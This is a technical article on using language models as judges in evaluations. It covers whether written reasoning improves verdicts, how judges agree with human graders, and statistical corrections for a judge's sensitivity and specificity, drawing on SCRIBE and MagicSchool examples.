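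The evaluator can decide how to treat inapplicable criteria after grading if the judge returns two fields, one for whether the criterion applies and one for the verdict, with a separate value for missing evidence. A program can then count the informational questions as passes when it filters training data and leave them out when it compares assistants, without running the judge again.

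## Whether reasoning before the verdict improves it

SCRIBE's judge writes out five steps before every verdict. Fawzi and colleagues never ran their prompts without those steps, so nobody knows how much the steps contributed to the judge's agreement with human graders. Other researchers have varied only the reasoning, and their results depend a lot on the judge and the rest of the prompt.

### Three kinds of reasoning

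A general instruction such as "think step by step" lets the judge choose its own steps, but a prompt can also spell out the steps for one criterion. SCRIBE's tool relevance judge, for example, has to work out which tools could supply the information before it looks at the ones the assistant chose. Most 2026 models also have built-in reasoning, which they write at length before they reply. This reasoning is often hidden from the user, and an effort setting controls how much the model does. GPT-4.1, SCRIBE's judge, has no built-in reasoning, so the written steps were its only reasoning. A newer judge with the same prompt would probably reason twice, once before replying and once in the written steps.

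All three can help because the judge writes down its evidence before giving a verdict. In the earlier example, the assistant requested data for week 4 and then described weeks 4 and 5. A judge that has just written "the assistant asked for week 4" is more likely to flag the claim about week 5 as unsupported.

The same mechanism can also make the verdict worse. If the judge misreads the trace and writes "weeks 4 and 5", the later steps build on that mistake and lead to a YES with a convincing explanation. A judge that starts by praising an answer may also be less likely to end with a NO.

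### Rationale first or verdict first

By default, the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study write a short critique and then a verdict. The researchers also tested a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. Compared with the default, this order made the judges better at recognising criteria that a response met and worse at recognising those it didn't, so part of the change was a shift towards leniency.

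The verdicts also served as rewards for training the two answering models. A stronger model then graded the trained models on four test sets, and the table averages the eight scores for each judge.

| Judge's output during training | Judge: Qwen2.5-3B | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| Verdict alone | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |

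The order made almost no difference with GPT-OSS-20B, but with the smaller judge, the default order performed worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then push it toward the wrong verdict.

That is plausible, but the table also gives a reason to doubt it. A critique that comes after the verdict can't influence it, so the two lower rows should differ only because of prompt wording and chance. Yet they are 0.010 apart with the smaller judge, slightly more than the 0.008 gap between the default and a verdict alone. In another test, with a larger answering model and a 7-billion-parameter judge, verdict-first beat the default by at most 0.009 on three of four test sets and lost by 0.035 on the fourth.

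The critiques were also brief. The examples in the default prompt are one sentence each, so the experiment provides little evidence about a six-step procedure like the one for SCRIBE's correctness criterion.

Some evaluators deliberately put the grades before the reasoning. The judge in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a paper on analysing the security of mobile networks, returns four sub-scores and then a short rationale, so that the rationale can't affect the scores.

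### What reasoning adds to a complete prompt

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback. They also removed the scoring criteria, the reference answer, or both. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's scores, averaged over five runs for each response, and human scores.

| In the prompt | Score alone | Reasoning, then score |
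|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning helped most when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference, presumably because the judge then had to work out what a good answer would contain. Even then, adding the criteria and reference helped far more than reasoning did. With a complete prompt, reasoning made no real difference, and the money was better spent on averaging several scores. The average of five scores given without reasoning had a correlation of 0.664, compared with 0.635 for a single score given after reasoning.

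GPT-4o is an old model without built-in reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately small Qwen 3 models chose the better of two responses. These models' built-in reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the prompt. These are the accuracy figures for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, with a rubric |
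|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Turning reasoning on raised the average by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. The gain was largest on reasoning problems, where the judge has to work out which response is right and a rubric barely helped. On safety, the rubric worked much better than reasoning because it spelled out the evaluator's policy on refusals, which a judge may not discover even by reasoning at length.

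Reasoning can also make a judge less accurate on a simple check. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small judges a question, the correct answer and a student's solution. Thirteen judges gave verdicts both in one word and after step-by-step reasoning. Eight were more accurate with one word on mathematics, but eight were more accurate with reasoning on general questions, many of which require common sense. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

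The likely reason is that a judge with a maths answer key only has to compare two results. But the one-word prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the researchers determined whether a solution was correct in the same way, so that instruction may explain some of the advantage on mathematics.

### Low and high effort

With current models, the more practical choice is how much built-in reasoning to use. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran ten reasoning models as judges at low and medium effort. The judges decided whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, with the right answer in the prompt. Changing the effort changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

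The study could hardly have found a large effect, though, because it treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed. This covered 553 of the 600 answers, and people decided the correct verdict for only the remaining 47. On those 47, effort changed accuracy by 0.3 points, even though about one verdict in seven changed.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found much the same with answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers at three levels of effort, and changing the level moved their average scores by at most 0.6% of full marks. But higher effort made the grades more repeatable. When Luna graded the same answer again, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 8% of full marks at low effort to 3.8% at high effort.

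Lin then removed the criteria from the rubric but kept the official answer, and reliability did not change. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the judges disagreed more and gave higher scores. Effort now mattered too, with Luna's scores on average 14.3% of full marks away from the full-rubric consensus at low effort and 11.4% at high effort. No human graded these answers, so the results show how closely the judges agree, not how well they match an examiner.

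*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' pass or fail decisions on 84% of 200 proofs at both the default and high reasoning settings. The high setting used about four times as much reasoning and cost $28.61 instead of $7.07. Ten decisions changed between the settings, but their effects on agreement with the experts cancelled out.

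GPT-OSS-120B, on a different sample, rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest. The 72% was only slightly better than failing every proof in that sample, which Grayzel's figures imply would have scored 68.5%. All the judges had a correct proof to compare with, so reasoning can still help when a reference is available. A valid proof can take a different approach from the reference, and the judge then has to follow the argument.

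The two models also started with different amounts of reasoning, about 2,400 tokens per proof by default for Gemini and very little for GPT-OSS. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's low setting likewise reduced reasoning without switching it off. These results are consistent with Jayarao and colleagues' large gains if a judge needs some reasoning on hard cases but more soon stops helping.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Having them write their own rubric first helped more, and the order of two answers then affected their choice 16% less often.

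Evaluators should report the reasoning effort setting because defaults differ between models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs, the default was medium for Luna and Gemini and undocumented for DeepSeek on the service they used.

### Rationales as an audit trail

A written rationale is useful even when it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. If SCRIBE's judge fails a correct answer and returns only NO, the developer can't tell why. If the judge also writes that the assistant passed a week number to a tool that needs a topic, the developer can see which rule in the prompt caused the error. Reading a few dozen rationales can also show that the judge interprets a word such as "harmless" differently from the evaluator.

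The rationale has to be specific for this to work. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a YES/NO prompt for checking rationales from judges that compare two answers. A rationale passes if it names a real fault in the worse answer or a real strength of the better one. It fails if it just says that one answer is more accurate, or mentions only formatting or length. The paper applies this check only where the verdict was right, which is a good way to find judges that reach the right verdict for poor reasons. A developer should also read the rationales for wrong verdicts to find out what needs fixing.

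But a rationale can be specific and sensible without having caused the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of the eight combinations, critiques written after the verdict passed more often than critiques written before it. The judge wrote these later critiques to justify a verdict it had already given, so they can't have influenced it.

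In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this by changing cues that shouldn't matter. Judges compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers kept both texts the same but hid the labels identifying their sources, showed them correctly, or swapped them. They also tried a meaningless badge. If the explanation changes with the label while the texts and the verdict stay the same, it can't be a faithful account of how the judge read the texts. These cues had substantial effects.

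Their remedy is to have the judge first write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. It must then base its scores on these notes, which it can't edit, before it ranks the summaries. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to the labels.

An evaluator could adapt the idea to SCRIBE's template, whose first three steps (the restatement and the summaries) are the same for every criterion. A single call could write these notes for all five judges. This would reduce output and prevent a judge from shaping the summary to suit its verdict. But one misreading in the notes could then spoil all five verdicts, so the judges should still receive the original trace.

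Chen and colleagues' editing test can also show whether the stated reason affects the verdict. If the evaluator removes the claim that the rationale cites as the fault and the verdict stays NO, something else caused the verdict.

### When criterion-specific steps earn their cost

None of these experiments removed only the reasoning steps from a prompt for one criterion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff came closest by comparing a minimal prompt with a long one that included a step-by-step procedure. With the long prompt, accuracy hardly changed, but the judges became stricter, and wrongly accepted answers fell from 81% to 52% of their errors. The long prompt also had more rules and examples, so the procedure may not have caused the change. Forcing a judge to go through a list can also backfire, as it did with some of Liao and colleagues' judges.

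SCRIBE's steps would be similarly hard to test because several of them contain rules. One step in the correctness prompt is to fail any incorrect tool use, and one in the actionability prompt gives informational questions an automatic YES. Deleting the steps would therefore change what counts as a YES. A fair test would first move those rules into the definitions, then compare each prompt with and without the instruction to write out the reasoning. Experts would need to label only the responses on which the verdict changed.

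Until someone runs that test, the steps look most worthwhile for correctness, where the judge has to match claims against evidence scattered through a long trace. They are probably also worthwhile for tool relevance, since the judge might otherwise overlook a better tool that the assistant never called. They are mostly wasted on spelling and grammar, and on any criterion that the judge can settle by comparing a short answer with a reference.

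A judge without built-in reasoning can benefit more from written steps than one that reasons before it replies. With a reasoning model, it makes sense to keep the rules, drop the instructions to restate and summarise, and ask for a verdict with one sentence naming the claim or passage that decided it. The evaluator can start with low reasoning effort and raise it only if the extra reasoning corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

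## What agreement with human graders shows

Before using GPT-4.1 to compare models, Fawzi and colleagues checked its verdicts against human ones. They took 20 responses, with the tool calls and outputs, from each of three models: the original Llama-3.1 8B, a SCRIBE model and Llama-3.3 70B. Two researchers each graded all 60 independently, and GPT-4.1 graded them five times. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with the variation across GPT-4.1's five runs.

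| Criterion | Researcher with researcher | GPT-4.1 with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.755 | 0.861 ± 0.000 |
| Actionability | 1.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Tool relevance | 0.843 | 0.775 ± 0.039 |
| Correctness | 0.843 | 0.814 ± 0.000 |
| Overall | 0.850 | 0.818 ± 0.014 |

Spelling and grammar is missing, probably because every response passed, in which case kappa is zero divided by zero.

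On these figures, GPT-4.1 grades about as well as a second researcher would. The differences between the columns are too small to mean much. If about 80% of responses pass, each extra disagreement among 60 responses lowers kappa by roughly 0.05. GPT-4.1's lower score on correctness therefore amounts to less than one extra disagreement, and its higher score on relevance to about two fewer.

The paper doesn't mention whether the researchers used these 60 responses when writing the prompts. Some of the rules, such as accepting "dsp_002" as a name for the course "dsp", are so specific that they look like fixes for particular mistakes. If the researchers revised the prompts using the same 60 responses, agreement on new ones is probably somewhat lower. None of the 60 came from the new course, Launching New Ventures, so the check doesn't cover the judge's verdicts on that course.

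### A perfect score on 60 responses

The kappa of 1.000 on actionability means no disagreements in 60 responses, which doesn't rule out a small error rate. If the judge disagreed with people at a rate $r$, it would get through 60 responses without a disagreement with probability

$$(1-r)^{60}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $r$ is 4.9%, so the true rate could still be about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses. Over the 192 test questions, a 5% rate would mean nine or ten wrong verdicts for each model. Running the judge five times doesn't help, because the 60 responses are the same each time.

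Some of the agreement was also easy to reach, because both the judge and the human graders automatically give informational questions a YES on actionability. Agreement on these questions only shows that both classified the question the same way. If 30 of the 60 questions were informational, only the other 30 responses tested how well the judge evaluates advice, and its error rate on those could be nearly 10%.

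The number of bad responses matters even more. If 12 of the 60 deserved a NO, a judge that catches only 78% of bad responses would still catch all 12 about one time in twenty.

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing which responses to label. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, compared a judge with two annotators on 741 facts. The judge had marked about 79% of all facts as supported, so the researchers drew equal numbers of supported and unsupported facts. An annotator who always answered "supported" would then agree with the judge about 50% of the time instead of 79%.

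But the judge in that check graded each fact separately, while the paper's main results came from grading facts in batches. Rao and Callison-Burch found that switching between separate and whole-rubric grading can change a good share of the verdicts, so the human check should use the same mode as the results it supports.

### The judge and the students

Fawzi and colleagues also asked 108 students to try three assistants: the fine-tuned ToolACE-8B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Each student received three feedback reports, one per course, and asked a different assistant three to five questions about each report. After each conversation, the student rated the assistant from 1 to 5 on relevance, usefulness, actionability, coverage and conciseness.

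The judge rated the fine-tuned 8B models above Llama 70B on actionability, with an odds ratio of 1.775 (p = 0.008). The students' ratings showed no significant difference between the three assistants on actionability (p = 0.816) or on the other four criteria.

The two tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The judge's result comes from fixed test questions about Digital Signal Processing, Éléments de Géomatique and Villes Africaines. The students asked their own questions, and instead of Villes Africaines they had Launching New Ventures, the course left out of the fine-tuning data. On that course, the judge's odds ratio was 0.67, which favoured Llama 70B but was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Even if the students had agreed with the judge completely, combining the courses would have removed much of the 8B model's lead.

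The scales differ too. The judge gave each response a YES or NO, while a student gave one rating to a whole conversation. The judge also passed informational questions automatically, a rule the students didn't have.

The student study was also unlikely to detect a difference of this size. An odds ratio of 1.775 corresponds to, for example, 85% of responses passing instead of 76%. If students rated vague responses two points lower, a gap of nine percentage points would change an assistant's average rating by about 0.18. With 108 ratings per assistant and a typical spread of one point, the study could reliably detect a difference of only about 0.4 or more. The analysis also treated the 324 ratings as if 324 different people had given them, which made differences harder to detect. Comparing each student's own three ratings would have removed the differences between generous and strict students.

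When students compared their three conversations side by side, 47.2% preferred GPT-4o, and the rest split evenly between the other two. If students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. This preference didn't show up in the ratings, so they are weak evidence that the assistants were equally good. The even split between the other two does suggest that students liked the 8B model about as much as Llama 70B.

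Students couldn't have confirmed the judge's correctness verdicts, because they weren't asked about correctness and the reports described someone else's behaviour in courses they weren't taking. On the new course, the judge found the 8B models significantly less correct than Llama 70B, a difference that a student reading a fluent answer would have had little chance of noticing.

The most direct comparison would be to run the judge on the students' own conversations. If the conversations it marked YES also got higher ratings from the students who had them, that would be good evidence that the judge identifies advice students find actionable.

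### When the judge also chose the training data

Part of the 8B models' lead over Llama 70B may also come from their training examples, which the judge filtered. Llama 70B had no such training, and the students had no reason to share the judge's preferences.

The filter also limits how well the human check applies to the fine-tuned model. If the judge tends to pass advice that names a topic but doesn't tell the student what to do about it, such examples get through the filter, the model learns to write more of them, and the same judge passes them again in the test. The judge would then miss more bad responses from the fine-tuned model than from the others. Only 20 of the 60 responses that people graded came from a SCRIBE model, and perhaps three or four of those 20 deserved a NO, which is far too few to detect this difference.

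The simplest remedy is to filter with one judge and test with another, preferably from a different model family. Human graders should also grade a separate sample of responses from each model in the comparison, because a judge that is lenient towards only one model can give it a false lead.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of judge error that kappa combines. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that get a YES, and specificity is the share of bad responses that get a NO.

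When most of the material is good, a judge can agree closely with human graders and still miss most of the faults. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked a set of sentence pairs for bad labels and agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of them. The panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty, so even if every flag was right, it found less than a third of the faults.

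The observed pass rate includes the good responses that the judge passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

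Suppose a judge passes 85% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The true rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.58, or 77.6%. Out of 1,000 responses, 776 are good and the judge passes 760 of them. It also passes 90 of the 224 bad ones, for a total of 850.

This judge also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If the true rate rises by 10 points, the observed rate rises by only 5.8, because every true difference is multiplied by 0.58, the denominator of the formula.

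Kappa alone isn't enough to make this correction. On correctness, GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.814 corresponds to about three or four disagreements in 60. Suppose there were three, in a sample of 48 good and 12 bad responses. If the judge passed three bad responses, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.75. If it instead failed three good ones, its sensitivity is 0.94 and its specificity is 1. Kappa is similar in the two cases (0.83 and 0.86), but the correction would change the fine-tuned ToolACE-8B's pass rate from 82.8% to 77% in the first case and 88% in the second. A validation study should therefore publish the counts of all four combinations of human and judge verdicts.

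### How wide the interval should be

The corrected rate is only as good as the estimates that go into it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that covers uncertainty from both the judged responses and the human labels. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

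where $p$ is the observed pass rate on $n$ responses, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of good and bad responses that people labelled.

For the judge above, an ordinary 95% interval on 192 responses runs from 80% to 90%, so it misses the true rate of 78%. Judging more responses makes this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong number. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, while the interval they propose contained it close to 95% of the time.

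The correction is also unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the denominator is 0.21 before squaring, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts it. If the judge passes 170 of 200 labelled responses and people pass 155, the judge is 7.5 points too generous, and an observed rate of 85% becomes 77.5%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

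$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the human pass rate and $\bar{J}$ is the judge's. The weight $\lambda$ is near 0 if the judge adds nothing and near 1 if it is accurate and has graded many more responses than people have. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction.

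The table applies the formulas from these two papers to the same judge, with 10,000 judged responses. Each figure is half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Human labels | People alone | Sensitivity and specificity | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±10.6 | ±11.7 | ±7.8 |
| 200 | ±5.8 | ±6.4 | ±4.3 |
| 500 | ±3.7 | ±4.2 | ±2.7 |

Correcting this judge's results for its sensitivity and specificity is slightly worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is worthwhile only if both are above about 0.85. At 0.90, it beats human labels alone when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

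Unlike prediction-powered inference, the sensitivity and specificity correction stays accurate when the labelled sample and the test set have different shares of good responses, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad responses are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this on a test set in which about half the responses were good. The correction's bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method, which also calibrates scores on labelled data, was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labelled sample was good. This makes the correction the better choice for an evaluator who reuses old labels on a new model.

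Samples chosen by the judge's verdict, as in the meeting study, need a different calculation. Suppose 85% of all the judge's verdicts are YES, and people label 200 of the YESes and 200 of the NOs, finding that 179 of the YESes and 21 of the NOs are good. Sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from this sample are both 0.895, and the correction turns the 85% into 94%. The right calculation weights each group by its share of all verdicts, which gives 0.85 × 179/200 + 0.15 × 21/200, or 78%.

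None of these methods makes a very small sample reliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the statistics tool evalstats, sets a minimum of 15 human labels for calculating anything at all, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels. For a single test set of 192 responses, having people grade all of them is often simplest.

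### Rare failures at MagicSchool

When a judge looks for rare failures, developers care less about the pass rate than about whether the responses it marks NO are worth reading. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI products used by millions of teachers. Each of its 21 judges checks for one failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and analysts read the flagged responses. The judges run after the fact and don't control what students see.

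The flags had become almost useless. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and disagreed with 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded one judge's model, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't changed.

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends heavily on how common failures are. If $b$ is the share of bad responses, then

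$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{specificity}}{b \times \text{specificity} + (1-b)(1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

The table uses the same judge as before, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60.

| Bad responses | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 160 | 88% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 61% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

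The judge is the same in every row. As the product improves and failures become rarer, the judge still wrongly flags 2% of the good responses, so a smaller share of its flags are correct.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They ran most judges several times, up to five, and flagged a response only if every run failed it. They chose the judge model separately for each failure. They softened the rubrics, so that a response failed only if the problem was unambiguous, dominated the response, or was clear from the whole response rather than just one checklist item. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise failed a response with three praise phrases close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five praise phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

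On 2,482 invented test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts, of which only 43 were confirmed failures. Precision could reach about one half only if false flags became nearly as rare as confirmed failures.

Softer rules could also have made the judges miss serious failures. During development, the team rejected a safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a homework question and ignored the student's distress. To test the new judges, the team wrote 570 responses with obvious violations, and the judges caught all of them. The responses were divided into 21 sets, and the smallest has only 12 cases, so the true catch rate for that set could be as low as 74%. The test also doesn't cover moderate failures.

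The precision figure also needs some caution. The team tuned the judges on the same cases that produced it, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The cases were designed to provoke failures, so precision on ordinary traffic may be lower.

The repeated runs probably contributed less than the rubrics. In an early test with three of the judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%. If false flags were independent between runs, a 2% rate would have fallen to 0.0008%. Most false flags evidently recurred, as errors built into a rubric would. The team's records also point to the rubric changes as the main cause of the improvement.

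Requiring unanimity also means missing more failures. If a single run catches a subtle failure 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 59% of the time. Unanimity suits a review queue with few analysts, but the resulting pass rate would overstate the product's quality.

### Google's method for auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*:

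- **Stability:** run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- **Agreement with experts:** use a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
- **Several judges:** give each criterion its own judge to limit the halo effect, and have at least two different models grade the same output.

SCRIBE's judge would do well on most of this audit. It was stable over five runs, had a high kappa and graded each criterion separately, but only one model did the grading. Its pass rates would still be uncorrected, because correcting them requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which stability and kappa don't provide. An evaluator who follows Google's method has to collect expert labels anyway, and can calculate sensitivity and specificity from the same labels.

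A second judge model is most useful for catching sudden changes. On the day the pass rate from MagicSchool's judge fell to 11%, a second judge on a different model would probably have kept passing most responses, suggesting that the problem was in the first judge and not the product. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a verdict is right, because the models may make the same mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.
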